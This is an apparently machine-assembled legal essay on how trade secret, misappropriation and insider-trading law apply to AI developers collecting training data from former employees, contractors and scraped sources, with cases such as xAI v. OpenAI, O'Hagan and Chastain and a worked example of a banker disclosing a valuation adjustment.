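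Some states let an employer sue before a former employee has misused any secrets, on the theory that the employee will inevitably use them in a similar job. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court used this theory to bar a PepsiCo manager for several months from a job at Quaker, which made Gatorade. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that California rejects the theory because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a ban on competing. The federal Act takes a middle position, allowing a judge to restrict someone's new job only on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows".

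### Hiring people whose firms will not sell data

Mercor's business depends on this freedom to use general skill. Tens of thousands of experts work part-time through Mercor for AI developers such as OpenAI and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), and investors have valued the company at $10 billion. The experts include doctors, lawyers and social workers. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, the host mentions a Mercor advertisement offering a poet $150 an hour.

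Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said at a TechCrunch conference in October 2025 that banks and law firms are reluctant to hand over data that would help a model do their own work. AI developers therefore pay former bankers and lawyers instead.

An expert might write a realistic task, a good answer to it, and a rubric, which is a list of points that a grader checks. For a valuation, one point might be whether the model subtracted the company's debts. Mercor used the same approach for APEX, its test of AI models, which Fortune (2025) describes as 200 tasks based on the work of investment bankers, lawyers, consultants and physicians. An expert can write all of this without a bank's files. Any competent banker knows to subtract the debts, so a bank would lose a lawsuit that claimed this as its secret.

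Mercor distinguishes between knowing a profession and knowing a company. In a post about AI agents, Mercor (2026) wrote that even a model that has perfected simulated tasks in law or finance still lacks "your company's internal context". It expects workers to supply that context by teaching agents "the intuition that lives in their head". Nobody has a complaint about secrecy when workers do this for their current employer, but a former employer may well have one if a past employee gives the same context to an AI developer.

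The risk grows when a developer hires many people from the same firm. One former associate might describe how a law firm staffs a merger, another how it sets its fees, and a third which clauses it gives up first in a negotiation. Each answer may sound like ordinary professional experience, but US law can protect a combination of known elements as a secret, and together the answers might come close to the firm's internal manual. The firm would struggle to prove this, since no single associate disclosed the combination and the developer may not have noticed assembling it.

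### Asking for the files themselves

AI developers also want real documents, which are harder to obtain lawfully. In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload work from their past and current jobs. According to Abdullahi's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (2026), OpenAI ran the project with Handshake AI, a training-data company, to test how well its systems do real work. *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* (Outlook Business) adds that OpenAI also meant to train its systems on the examples.

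OpenAI asked contractors for "concrete outputs" (documents, spreadsheets, presentations, images and code repositories) rather than descriptions. Contractors had to pair each file with the request that led to it, such as a manager's instruction, and OpenAI preferred complex work that had taken a long time. It told them to remove proprietary and personal information first and gave them a tool for this called "Superstar Scrubbing".

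Storyboard18 reports that legal experts objected to OpenAI relying on contractors to recognise and remove confidential material. The objection is strong because a contractor may not know what a former employer treats as secret, and has a financial reason to decide that a good file is safe to send. The employer, which knows what is secret, has no part in the decision. Removing a client's name and phone number also leaves in place the reasoning that makes a complex file useful for training and may also make it valuable to the employer. Many confidentiality agreements cover the whole document, so a contractor who uploads a cleaned copy may still break one.

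Mercor also offered to pay professionals for work they had produced at previous employers, according to AI Productivity, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. But people Mercor approached on LinkedIn said they did not own the rights, according to *Journal* reporting quoted by Law in Action.

*Finance Document Licensing*, a listing on Mercor's jobs site, asks for real Word files such as credit memos, deal valuations and board updates. Under Mercor's stated rules, sellers may submit only files they personally created and have the right to share. The rules exclude anything that a current or former employer owns, that is under a confidentiality restriction, or that someone else holds the copyright to.

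Few people seem able to sell a credit memo under those rules. A bank owns the memos its employees write. A freelance consultant may own the copyright in one but has usually promised the client confidentiality. That leaves people who ran their own business, and perhaps some consultants whose former clients have given permission. If every seller obeyed the listing, Mercor would probably receive few of the documents it asks for. The rules are still useful to Mercor in a lawsuit, because they are evidence that it did not encourage anyone to break a promise.

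A company's secrets can also reach a training-data firm without anyone uploading a file. Law in Action reports that the data stolen from Mercor allegedly included screenshots from contractors' computers. Contractors are suing Mercor, partly because they say the breach exposed information about their other employers.

### Why xAI lost to OpenAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight xAI engineers and executives left for OpenAI that summer. Beck Reed Riden recounts the most serious allegations: one engineer, Xuechen Li, uploaded all of xAI's source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, copied source code to his own device. The other allegations were weaker. Courthouse News reports that two employees kept work chats on their devices and later shared information from them with an outsider, and that a third tried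 and failed to open an xAI document after joining OpenAI.

Judge Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described its employees' conduct but not any by OpenAI. Fraiture took the code a day after accepting OpenAI's offer and about a month before he started. In tentative remarks before the hearing, the judge wrote that OpenAI would be responsible if he had used the code in his work there, but xAI had no facts to show that he did. If taking the code were enough, she wrote, any company could be sued for hiring someone who had secretly taken files on the way out.

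Li never worked at OpenAI. xAI had obtained a court order that kept him from starting until it confirmed that he had deleted its files, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. Beck Reed Riden points out that winning this order hurt xAI later, because Li could not have used the code at OpenAI without working there.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI asked to pause the case for six months to gather evidence, that OpenAI called this an attempt to "bully" former employees, and that Lin refused. The new complaint focused on a presentation Li had given to OpenAI's engineers while he was applying for the job. xAI said that his slides described how it had trained Grok 4 and that the first page had the words "confidential material" on it.

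On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed the case for good. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* gives these reasons:

- **OpenAI did not induce a disclosure.** It asked Li to talk about a past project, which is a routine part of hiring. xAI had no facts to show that OpenAI asked for secrets.
- **OpenAI did not know it was hearing secrets.** xAI did not say that Li had shown the slides, or how detailed they were. The label did not name xAI, so it could have referred to Li's promise to keep his talks with OpenAI private.
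- **Hearing a secret is not acquiring it.** Even if OpenAI had known, Lin read the Act as requiring some active effort to get the secret.

The first reason is the most persuasive, because almost every job interview covers past work. The third is more doubtful, because OpenAI requested the presentation and chose who would attend, unlike a company that receives a stranger's letter. Lin would answer that asking for a presentation is different from asking for a secret, but then the third reason depends heavily on the first.

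Lin had to decide only whether xAI's allegations, if true, would make OpenAI liable, so the ruling does not establish that OpenAI has none of xAI's secrets. OpenAI has always denied having any.

The same reasoning would protect OpenAI less well if a former employer sued over the Handshake project. OpenAI asked those contractors for files, so it could not claim to have received them passively. Lin also contrasted xAI's case with one in which a company had received a technical report marked with its rival Genentech's name and the words "Internal Only". A contractor's spreadsheet could easily carry a similar label. Careful scrubbing might remove the label but leave the secret, giving OpenAI less reason to know whose it was. A court might not accept that as an excuse from a company that had asked for real work files and supplied the scrubbing tool. OpenAI's best defence would be its instruction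 to leave out proprietary information.

Apple has since made similar accusations against OpenAI. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that in August 2026 Apple said at least eleven more former employees had kept or used its information, and alleged "misappropriation at the organizational level". That allegation addresses the gap in xAI's case. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that in October OpenAI told the court that one of its own former employees had given Apple confidential files about an unreleased product.

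### Proving that a secret went into a model

If xAI's case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used what the employees took. In an ordinary case, signs of use are often visible from outside. For example, a salesperson leaves with a customer list, and six months later the new employer is calling those customers. Beck Reed Riden describes a software case in which the defendant's program had the same bugs as Autodesk's, which suggested that someone had copied the code.

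Speed can also be evidence. WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued a rival founded by its former chief executive. The rival had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time. The rival had also mounted its radar on the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did but most competitors did not. The expert said that WeRide's code would work only with the radar in that position. In 2019 a federal judge found this evidence enough for a temporary order against the rival.

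Beck Reed Riden argues that such signs are much harder to read in AI. Every large developer releases more capable models every few months, so a sudden improvement proves little. Even a model's developers often cannot tell what it has retained.

This problem seems limited, because a plaintiff can often show that a secret was used without looking inside the model. Much of what xAI said it had lost was source code and training methods. If OpenAI had used them, there would be traces in its own code and engineering records, which an expert could compare in the usual way. If the secret is a document, the plaintiff can search the training dataset for a copy. Courts define use broadly, and putting a stolen file into a training set would probably count as use, whatever the model learned from it. What the model learned matters more for damages, because the plaintiff has to show what the developer gained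 or what the plaintiff lost.

Getting that far is harder. A plaintiff can usually demand the other side's records only after the judge has refused to dismiss the case, and xAI never reached that stage. Until then, a plaintiff must rely on what it can see from outside. It must also describe its secret precisely enough for the defendant to respond, which is difficult for a company that doesn't fully understand its own system.

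A company can prepare by planting false entries in its records, as Rural did in its telephone directory. Suppose the lift company adds three breakdowns that never happened, each with an invented repair time between 1 and 1,000 minutes. If an AI model were guessing at random, its chance of getting all three times right would be 1 in 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, or one in a billion. Three correct answers would therefore be strong evidence that the file was in the training data, though they wouldn't show who had put it there or whether the developer knew. A wrong answer would prove almost nothing, because models rarely memorise something they have seen only once.

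Looking for a copied file or an odd figure doesn't work when a former employee has explained a method in their own words. The model might also have learned the same method from a textbook. Evidence would have to come from the employee or from the developer's record of what it asked for and received.

### A banker, a template and a spreadsheet

Suppose Dana spent six years at an investment bank valuing restaurant chains. She signed a confidentiality agreement and an invention-assignment agreement. She now works part-time for a company that supplies training data to an AI developer.

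Her first task is to explain how bankers value a chain. She writes that one common method divides next year's cash by the gap between a discount rate, which reflects risk, and the expected rate of growth:

value = cash ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

A chain that will produce $2 million next year, with a discount rate of 11% and growth of 3%, is worth $2 million ÷ 0.08, or $25 million. Finance students learn this formula, so it is part of Dana's general skill, and the bank has no claim to it even if she first learned it there.

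Next the company asks for a template, and Dana rebuilds from memory the one she used at the bank. It has rows for rent, wages and food costs, and the standard formula at the bottom. Another experienced banker would produce something similar, so this too probably counts as general skill. The bank might cite her confidentiality agreement, but a court would be reluctant to read it as a ban on laying out a valuation.

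Then she remembers that the bank adds 1.5 percentage points to the discount rate for chains that rely on delivery apps, because it found from 140 past deals that they fail more often than buyers expect. When she enters this in the template, the chain's value falls to $2 million ÷ 0.095, or about $21 million. A rival that knew the figure could avoid overpaying by $4 million. The bank paid to learn it, keeps it private and benefits because others don't know it.

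Here Dana has disclosed a trade secret and broken her confidentiality agreement, even though she has taken no file. The bank would have had a much weaker claim if she had written only that delivery makes a chain riskier, which many bankers would say.

Finally, Dana finds an original spreadsheet on an old laptop, replaces the client's name with "Company A" and uploads it. If the spreadsheet contains the 1.5-point adjustment, she has disclosed the secret again. Uploading it would be wrong even if it contained only public figures and the textbook formula, because the bank owns the file and the copyright in any original text in it, and she promised to keep the bank's documents private. If the deal is still unannounced, securities law may also restrict what people who learn of it can do.

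The developer's position is different because it promised the bank nothing. It may have no reason to suspect that a figure in a rebuilt template came from the bank, and under Lin's reasoning it would then not be liable for misappropriation. The original spreadsheet is riskier for the developer, since the bank's logo on a second sheet would give it reason to suspect that the file was someone else's. Copyright infringement also does not require knowledge, so the developer might have to rely on fair use for any text it copied.

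If the bank discovers what happened and writes to the developer, the developer can no longer claim ignorance. It can delete the spreadsheet the same day, but if it has already trained a model on the file, it can't reliably remove the 1.5 points without retraining. The bank would also find it hard to show that the model learned them.

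## Insider trading as misappropriation, and how far the analogy reaches

Suppose the spreadsheet on Dana's old laptop had described an unannounced takeover. If she had bought shares in the target company, she would have committed insider trading. Uploading the file to train an AI model would also have used the same secret for her own gain, against the bank's wishes. US judges have spent half a century working out why such trading is wrong, and some of their reasoning applies to the upload.

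### Theft instead of unfairness

Insider trading is wrong because the trader uses information that belongs to someone else. Levine (2026), in *Insider Trading on War*, writes that it "is not about fairness; it is about theft". Many people think the wrong is unfairness to whoever is on the other side of the trade, but investors compete to find out things that others don't know, and their trades move prices closer to what shares are worth.

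Suppose two investors learn that a lift manufacturer's sales have collapsed. One found out by counting lorries outside the factory for a month, and the other audits the manufacturer's accounts. Both sell their shares to buyers who don't know about the collapse. The buyers lose the same amount in each case, but only the auditor has broken the law. The Bloomberg View column *Insider Trading, Bitcoin and Libor* praises investors who find things out through "shoe leather and elbow grease". An AI developer that gathers its own data resembles the investor who counted lorries.

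The law behind the slogan is narrower than a ban on theft. Levine (2025) explains in *The FBI Found Some Insider Betting* that no US statute specifically bans insider trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, relies on section 10(b) of a 1934 statute, which bans any "deceptive device" in connection with buying or selling securities. The government must therefore show that a trader deceived someone, and courts took decades to agree on who the deceived person was.

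### A limited property in news

The idea that a company can own information it gathered, at least against some people, predates modern insider trading law. During the First World War, the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative of about 950 newspapers, spent some $3.5 million a year on gathering news. Its rival, the International News Service (INS), read AP stories on public bulletin boards and in early editions on the East Coast, then telegraphed them west, sometimes after rewriting them. Because morning comes later in California, INS's customers there could print the AP's news as early as the AP's own members.

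In the Supreme Court's *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918), Justice Mahlon Pitney accepted that nobody owns the news itself, so anyone who read an AP story could repeat it. But he held that fresh news was "quasi property" between competitors. INS was trying to "reap where it has not sown", because it sold the AP's product without paying to gather it. The Court upheld an order barring INS from copying AP news until its commercial value had passed.

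Pitney treated tips differently. A news agency could read a rival's report of a factory fire, send its own reporter and sell what the reporter found. On that reasoning, an AI developer could use the restaurant firm's list to decide which restaurants to phone, but couldn't take the answers the firm had collected.

Two dissents in *INS v. AP* (1918) made arguments that AI developers make today. Holmes objected that property "does not arise from value", since people can profit from many things that the law lets everyone use. Brandeis stressed that INS had learned the news lawfully, by reading public boards and buying newspapers.

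Later courts moved towards the dissenters. In 1929 the appeals judge Learned Hand refused to protect a silk maker whose popular pattern a rival had copied, and read the 1918 decision as covering little beyond news. In 1938 the Supreme Court held that federal courts could not make general common law, so each state could decide whether to keep the 1918 rule.

New York kept a small part of the misappropriation claim, for "hot news". In *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), the NBA sued over a pager that showed live scores. The Second Circuit held that a hot-news claim escapes copyright preemption only if the company gathered time-sensitive information at a cost, a direct competitor is free-riding on it, and the free-riding is serious enough to threaten the existence or quality of the company's product. The NBA lost because Motorola's partner paid its own people to follow the games.

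Pitney's rule would have helped the restaurant firm, because the firm pays staff to phone restaurants and the developer's assistant competes with its site. The firm would probably fail the 1997 test, because data such as the width of a bathroom door isn't time-sensitive. A newspaper whose scoops appear in an AI search product within minutes has a better case, but still a difficult one. In 2011 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by banks against a website that published their stock recommendations each morning. The site was reporting, with credit, what the banks had recommended, and the developer of an AI assistant that names the newspaper could make the same argument. In April 2025 a federal judge dismissed the New York Times's misappropriation claim against OpenAI and Microsoft because copyright law displaced it.

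### An advantage breaches no duty

For a time, insider trading law rested on fairness. Manabat's *Artificial Insider* traces this approach to a 1961 decision in which the SEC said that insiders must either disclose the material facts they know or not trade. In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur* (1968), the Second Circuit adopted this rule and applied it to anyone with material inside information.

The Supreme Court rejected such a broad duty in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Vincent Chiarella worked for a printer that produced takeover documents. The bidders had hidden the names of their targets, but Chiarella worked them out from other details, bought shares and made about $30,000. The government said he should have told the sellers what he knew. The Court held that silence is fraud only when there is a duty to speak, and that merely possessing nonpublic information does not create one. Chiarella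 had no such duty because he had no relationship with the sellers.

*Dirks v. SEC* (1983) applied the same reasoning to tips. A former employee of an insurance company told Raymond Dirks, a stock analyst, that the company was committing fraud. Dirks investigated and told clients, who sold their shares. The Court held that someone who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider breached that duty by disclosing the information for personal benefit and the recipient knew or should have known of the breach. Dirks's source wanted to expose the fraud, so neither of them had breached a duty.

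These rulings favour AI developers that have good data and owe no one a duty over it. A developer with ten years of lift breakdown records wrongs no one merely by having an advantage over a developer with none. *Dirks* would help the developer less if a customer of the repair company broke a promise by selling it a copy of the records. The price would plainly be a personal benefit to the customer, and a developer that knew about the promise would resemble a trader who knew that a tip was improper.

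### Carpenter, O'Hagan and the deceived source

*Chiarella* left open whether a trader who owed the seller no duty might still defraud the company the information came from. The question soon arose at the *Wall Street Journal*, whose column "Heard on the Street" could move share prices. One of the column's writers, R. Foster Winans, told stockbrokers in advance which companies he would write about. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Fair To All People*, the scheme netted $690,000.

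The only secret was what the *Journal* would print the next day, since the column contained no inside information from the companies it discussed. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court unanimously treated this secret as the newspaper's property and upheld the convictions for mail and wire fraud, which are schemes to obtain money or property by deception through the mail or electronic communications. The Court quoted Pitney's description of news as a business's stock in trade. The *Journal* didn't need to show any loss, because the scheme had deprived it of exclusive use of its own information. The justices split evenly, however, on securities fraud.

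Coffee (1988) objected in *Hush!* that the ruling equated leaking confidential information with embezzlement, which was inconsistent with most trade secret legislation. His concern seems justified, because if any confidential fact, however worthless, counts as property, an employee could face prison for a leak that would not support a trade secret lawsuit.

James O'Hagan was a partner at Dorsey & Whitney, a law firm advising the British company Grand Metropolitan on a possible bid for Pillsbury, the American food company. He did no work on the deal, but he bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million when Grand Metropolitan announced its bid. He owed Pillsbury's shareholders no duty, so under *Chiarella* his silence did not defraud them.

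In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court adopted the misappropriation theory, which treats the fraud as a deception of the information's source. O'Hagan had deceived his firm and its client by pretending to be loyal while secretly using their information. The deception was complete when he traded, not when he learned of the client's takeover bid.

Under this reasoning, a lawyer who tells the source that he plans to trade deceives nobody and does not violate section 10(b), even if the source objects. Freeman (2007), in *Can Disclosure Set You Free?*, notes that the ruling therefore appears to make disclosure a defence. The Court added that a trader who owes loyalty to two parties must tell both, so O'Hagan could not have avoided liability by telling only his firm. Even if he had told both, he might still have been liable under state law for disloyalty.

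### Whether a promise of secrecy is a promise not to use

O'Hagan was a lawyer, so his duty of loyalty was clear. Most companies that share data with each other have only a contract, and *SEC v. Cuban* shows how much its wording can matter.

In 2004 the businessman Mark Cuban owned 6.3% of Mamma.com, a search engine company. Its chief executive told him in confidence that the company planned to sell new shares to private investors, which would dilute his stake. *Erosion of the Fiduciary Duty Requirement in Insider Trading Actions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) reports that Cuban said, "Well, now I'm screwed. I can't sell." He soon sold all his shares and avoided a loss of more than $750,000.

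The trial judge dismissed the SEC's case in 2009. According to WilmerHale's *Cuban Insider Trading Decision Will Refine Use of Confidentiality Agreements*, he held that when two parties have no relationship of loyalty, liability requires an explicit or implicit promise not to trade on the information or otherwise use it, and a promise to keep it secret is not enough.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, revived the case in 2010. Kramer Levin's *Securities Enforcement Alert* quotes the court as calling the alleged understanding "more than a simple confidentiality agreement". Cuban's remark about being unable to sell was evidence of this. The court did not decide whether a promise of secrecy alone would be enough. It also declined to rule on an SEC rule that says it is, as Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Well, Now I'm Screwed. I Can't Sell* reports. Back in the trial court, the judge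 again required at least an implicit agreement not to use the information, according to Fox Rothschild's *SEC v. Cuban*. A jury cleared Cuban in 2013.

The lift repair company's customer promised only not to share the breakdown file. Suppose it trains a model on the file to predict failures so that it can cancel its maintenance contract, and nobody outside its office sees the file or the model. Under the 2009 ruling, the customer has not misappropriated anything, even though the repair company would object strongly.

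That result seems right for companies that bargain as equals, because the repair company could have written "use only to schedule repairs" into the contract. The same result would be wrong for the company's own lawyer or engineer, whose job includes not using the company's information against it. Some contracts already restrict use as well as disclosure. Michael, Griswold and colleagues note in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* that a confidentiality agreement may forbid using deal information for any financial benefit. Such a clause would probably cover training a commercial model.

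### An outsider who lies to get in

Someone with no duty to a company can still deceive it. In October 2007 a hacker downloaded the quarterly results of IMS Health, a US healthcare data company, from a secure server a few hours before their release. Within 40 minutes Oleksandr Dorozhko, a Ukrainian trader, began spending about $41,700 on options that would pay off only if IMS's shares fell sharply and soon. The shares dropped 28% the next morning, and he made a $286,000 profit. The SEC alleged that Dorozhko was the hacker.

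The trial judge ruled for Dorozhko because he had no relationship with IMS, noting that in more than seventy years no federal court had held that someone who steals information and trades on it violates section 10(b). In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), the Second Circuit overturned her decision. The judges reasoned that silence is fraudulent only if there is a duty to speak, but everyone in business has a duty not to mislead, and a hacker who pretends to be someone else to reach restricted information is lying. They were unsure whether exploiting a flaw in the code is also deceptive, because it might be "mere theft", and sent the case back to find out how the hacker had got in.

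The distinction fits awkwardly with Levine's slogan. A burglar who breaks a window and reads the takeover plans has stolen information in the ordinary sense, but has perhaps deceived nobody. Section 10(b) may therefore leave that burglar to other laws, though it may cover one who gets in by claiming to be the cleaner. In *Reframing the Misappropriation Theory of Insider Trading Liability*, Nagy argues that the theory the Supreme Court endorsed in *O'Hagan* is too narrow.

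### Dishonesty without property

Nathaniel Chastain was head of product at OpenSea, an online marketplace for NFTs, which are digital collectibles recorded on a blockchain. He chose which NFTs to feature on the company's website, and their prices usually rose when they appeared there. Chastain bought about fifteen of them beforehand, mostly through anonymous accounts, and made about $57,000.

Kotlarsky, Michaelson and Zales point out in *Chastain* that prosecutors charged Chastain with wire fraud, whereas most criminal insider trading cases involve securities fraud. Wire fraud requires no trade in securities, but the defendant must have aimed to obtain money or property. The trial judge told the jurors that OpenSea's choice of NFTs could be its property even if it had no commercial value to the company. He also said they could find a scheme to defraud if Chastain had departed from "fundamental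 honesty and fair play", and they convicted him.

In *United States v. Chastain* (2025), the Second Circuit threw out the convictions because two jury instructions were wrong. The majority held that confidential information is property under the wire fraud statute only if it has commercial value to the company that holds it. OpenSea charged its usual 2.5% fee whichever NFT it featured, and did not trade the featured NFTs itself. The jury had asked whether the information could be confidential if Chastain thought it was but the co-founder who signed his confidentiality agreement did not. The majority feared that the jurors had convicted him for being unethical.

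Judge José Cabranes dissented. According to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Narrows Scope of Federal Criminal Fraud Statute*, he relied largely on the statement in *Carpenter* that losing exclusive use of information is enough. The majority replied that the *Journal* sold its news, so its exclusivity was worth money. The majority's rule is safer, because under the trial judge's instructions an employee could commit a federal crime by dishonestly using almost any private fact about the office. The judges cited building access codes and employees' addresses as examples of information a company may compile for business reasons without owning it in this sense.

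Under the *Chastain* test, a company's archive could become property simply because AI developers want it as training data. A company might have kept ten years of internal emails that nobody ever wanted to buy. Once developers start paying for such archives, the emails have commercial value to the company because it could license them. The company would still have to show that secrecy affects the price, which it could probably do if buyers pay more for exclusive data.

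### From trading to training

The misappropriation theory has five parts that a developer's training run can be compared with.

| Part | In O'Hagan's case | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A law firm and its client | The originating company |
| Duty | A lawyer's loyalty | A job, a promise, or nothing |
| Deception | He pretended to be loyal while trading | Hidden copying, a false identity, or none |
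| Use | He bought shares and options | The developer trains a model |
| Harm | The firm and client lost exclusive use of the secret | The same, if the data was secret |

Section 10(b) does not apply to a training run, because nobody buys or sells a security. A prosecutor could instead consider wire fraud, which covers any scheme to obtain property by deception over electronic networks. The repair company cannot normally bring a wire fraud case itself, so for most companies the comparison with insider trading is more useful as a moral argument than as grounds for a lawsuit.

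Birch copied the restaurant firm's public pages without an account. It is in the same position as the investor who counts lorries, because the firm published its list and Birch owes it no loyalty. Kamp, in *Alternative Data Accumulation, Investment Management and the Ever-Present Spectre of Insider Trading*, reaches a similar conclusion about hedge funds that trade shares using scraped data. Section 10(b) could apply to those trades, but he finds that the funds will rarely be liable.

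Kamp also considers whether a website's terms could create a duty like a lawyer's or an employee's. That seems doubtful, because a company that shows its web pages to strangers is not trusting them with anything. If Birch's bot passed a CAPTCHA by posing as a human, the firm could cite *Dorozhko* and argue that Birch lied about its identity. But the hacker in that case reached information that was off limits to the public, while any human could read the restaurant list.

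The repair company's customer fits the misappropriation theory best, provided that it promised not to use the file as well as not to share it. The company trusted the customer with a valuable file, and the customer hid what it was doing and gained something the company would have charged for. If the customer promised only not to share the file, the comparison depends on how one reads *Cuban*.

When Dana discloses the 1.5 points, she breaks a duty that continued after she left the bank. Winans and O'Hagan were still working for the people they deceived, who kept trusting them with new secrets. The bank no longer trusts Dana with new secrets, so her deception is less active, though she still hides the breach from the bank, which she promised not to betray. The comparison does not apply at all to the valuation formula and the ordinary template, which are part of her general skill.

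*Dorozhko* applies most directly to a developer that uses fake customer accounts to get past a login page, as Anthropic says some rivals did to query Claude. The developer's lie can be deceptive even if it owes no duty of loyalty. Whether the lie obtained any property is a harder question. A private database with forty subscribers looks much like the *Journal*'s unpublished column, but a forum that lets anyone join and read a billion posts has hardly kept them confidential. The forum may have a commercial interest in controlling who copies the posts in bulk, but in 2023 the Supreme Court held that the right to control one's assets is not by itself property under the wire fraud statute.

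Suppose a developer writes to a publisher, "On Tuesday we will copy your archive and train on it." Because the developer has deceived nobody, a misappropriation claim would fail under *O'Hagan*, even if the publisher refused permission. The publisher might still sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract, since neither claim requires deception.

A warning can help the source a great deal, even if many people will feel that a company that takes something openly is no better than one that takes it in secret. If O'Hagan had told Grand Met about his plan, Grand Met could have asked a court to stop him. The repair company could demand its file back from a customer that announced a training run. But once the restaurant firm's pages are public, a warning gives it little power to prevent the copying unless it takes them down or puts them behind a login.

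An announcement may also come too late to prevent liability. In *SEC v. Rocklage* (2006), a chief executive's wife learned from him that a drug trial had failed, and then told him that she would tip off her brother. A federal appeals court held that telling him did not defeat the SEC's claim, because she had allegedly obtained the news by letting him think she would keep it secret. A developer that signs a confidentiality agreement while secretly intending to train on the data would be in a similar position, even if it later disclosed its plan.

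### Proving use and measuring the gain

Insider trading law may also help AI developers and their accusers with the problem of proving that someone used information and did not merely have it. Axelrod and Engelmyer's *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* describes a disagreement among US appeals courts. In the Second Circuit, the government need only prove that the trader knowingly possessed the information when trading, while other courts require proof that the trader used it.

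Suppose the lift customer's model correctly predicts that a certain door motor will fail after seven years. The training set contained both the breakdown file and the manufacturer's manuals. Under a rule based on possession, the repair company would have to prove only that the file was in the training set. If the rule were based on use, the company might have to prove what the model learned from the file, which is usually impossible.

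The Eleventh Circuit took a middle course in *SEC v. Adler* (1998) that seems the best fit for training. It held that an insider who trades while holding secret information has probably used it, but may offer evidence to the contrary. Under the same rule, the customer could offer evidence by, for example, training a small model on the manuals alone and checking whether it makes the same prediction. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the data and computers needed to run such a test.

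The gain is harder to measure in AI training than in insider trading. O'Hagan bought specific shares and options and sold them for an identifiable profit. If a developer trains a model on ten million documents and sells subscriptions to it, there is no similar way to calculate how much of the income came from one company's file. A model trained only on the breakdown file would be much closer to O'Hagan's case, because the customer could compare its repair bills before and after using the model.

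### The rival account, based on fairness

Not everyone accepts that insider trading is wrong because it is theft. Karmel (2017), in *The Fiduciary Principle of Insider Trading Needs Revision*, calls the misappropriation theory unsound because the source of the information could lawfully have traded on it. Grand Met could have bought some Pillsbury shares itself before announcing its bid. The people who sold to it would have missed the same price rise as those who sold to O'Hagan. If the sellers' loss is what makes the trade wrong, it shouldn't matter whether the buyer had Grand Met's permission.

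Levine argues that the sellers' loss is not what makes insider trading wrong. Grand Met paid its advisers and took the risk of bidding, so it may use what it knows. This explains why O'Hagan wronged his client, but it gives the sellers no grounds for complaint. Haire (1998) observes that the misappropriation theory looks at first like an odd compromise. It requires a breach of duty, but covers traders who owe nothing to the people they trade with.

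Some rules do protect other traders directly. An SEC rule on takeover bids forbids trading on secret information by almost anyone who knows it came from the bidder or the target, even if they breach no duty. The Supreme Court upheld its use against O'Hagan. The European Union goes further and bars anyone from trading on information that they know, or ought to know, is inside information. The usual justification is that ordinary investors will stay away from a market where they expect to lose to insiders, which makes it harder for companies to raise money.

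A rule against trading on any informational advantage would punish an investor who researched a company by counting its lorries. In 1979 the law professor Victor Brudney proposed a narrower test, which treats an advantage as unfair only if others cannot lawfully overcome it, however hard they work. By this test, trading on the lorry count is fair because anyone could make the same count, but trading on the auditor's files is unfair because outsiders have no lawful way to read them.

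Brudney's test, if applied to data, would often help people other than the originating company. If the test protects rival AI developers, scraping a public website is harmless because they can scrape it too. Giving one developer an exclusive licence to a large archive would be suspect, even though the originating company agreed to it and was paid. The natural remedy would be to open the archive to every developer, which a company that claims the data as its own would oppose.

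The two accounts also differ on leaks. If the breakdown file appears on a public forum, a developer that downloads it has no unfair advantage over rivals that can do the same. Under the theft account, the repair company can still object that the developer is using something stolen from it, even if it has no legal claim once the file is public.

Fairness could also protect people who deal with the model's user. Suppose the repair company sells its file to a lift insurer, which trains a model to predict breakdowns. A building owner asks for a quote, unaware that her brand of lift tends to fail in its eleventh year. The insurer knows this and excludes that year from the policy. Nobody has done anything wrong under the theft account, because the repair company agreed to the use and was paid for it. But the owner may still have a complaint under the fairness account, regardless of the repair company's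 permission.

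## Moral arguments for and against the company's claim

The restaurant firm has a weak legal case against Birch, the developer that copied its public pages without opening an account. Nobody owns the facts on the list, the list is not secret, and Birch probably never accepted the firm's terms. The firm's owners may still believe that Birch has wronged them.

If the firm's claim is sound, it might have either a right to exclude Birch or a right to payment. A right to exclude would let the firm refuse Birch at any price, while a right to payment would let Birch train without asking, as long as it paid. In the United States, songwriters have only a right to payment when a band wants to record a song that the songwriter has already released. The band can record it without permission if it pays a fee fixed by law.

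### Locke's argument from labour

The English philosopher John Locke, in *Two Treatises on Government* (1689), tried to explain how one person could come to own part of a world that everyone held in common. He began from the claim that every man "has a property in his own person" and in the work of his hands. Someone who picks an apple from a wild tree adds their own work to it, and so makes it theirs. Adapted to the restaurant list, the argument runs:

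1. The firm's staff own their labour and have sold it to the firm.
2. By phoning restaurants, they mixed that labour with facts that nobody owned.
3. Whoever mixes labour with something unowned comes to own it, provided they leave "enough and as good" for others.
4. So the firm owns the list and may forbid others to train on it.

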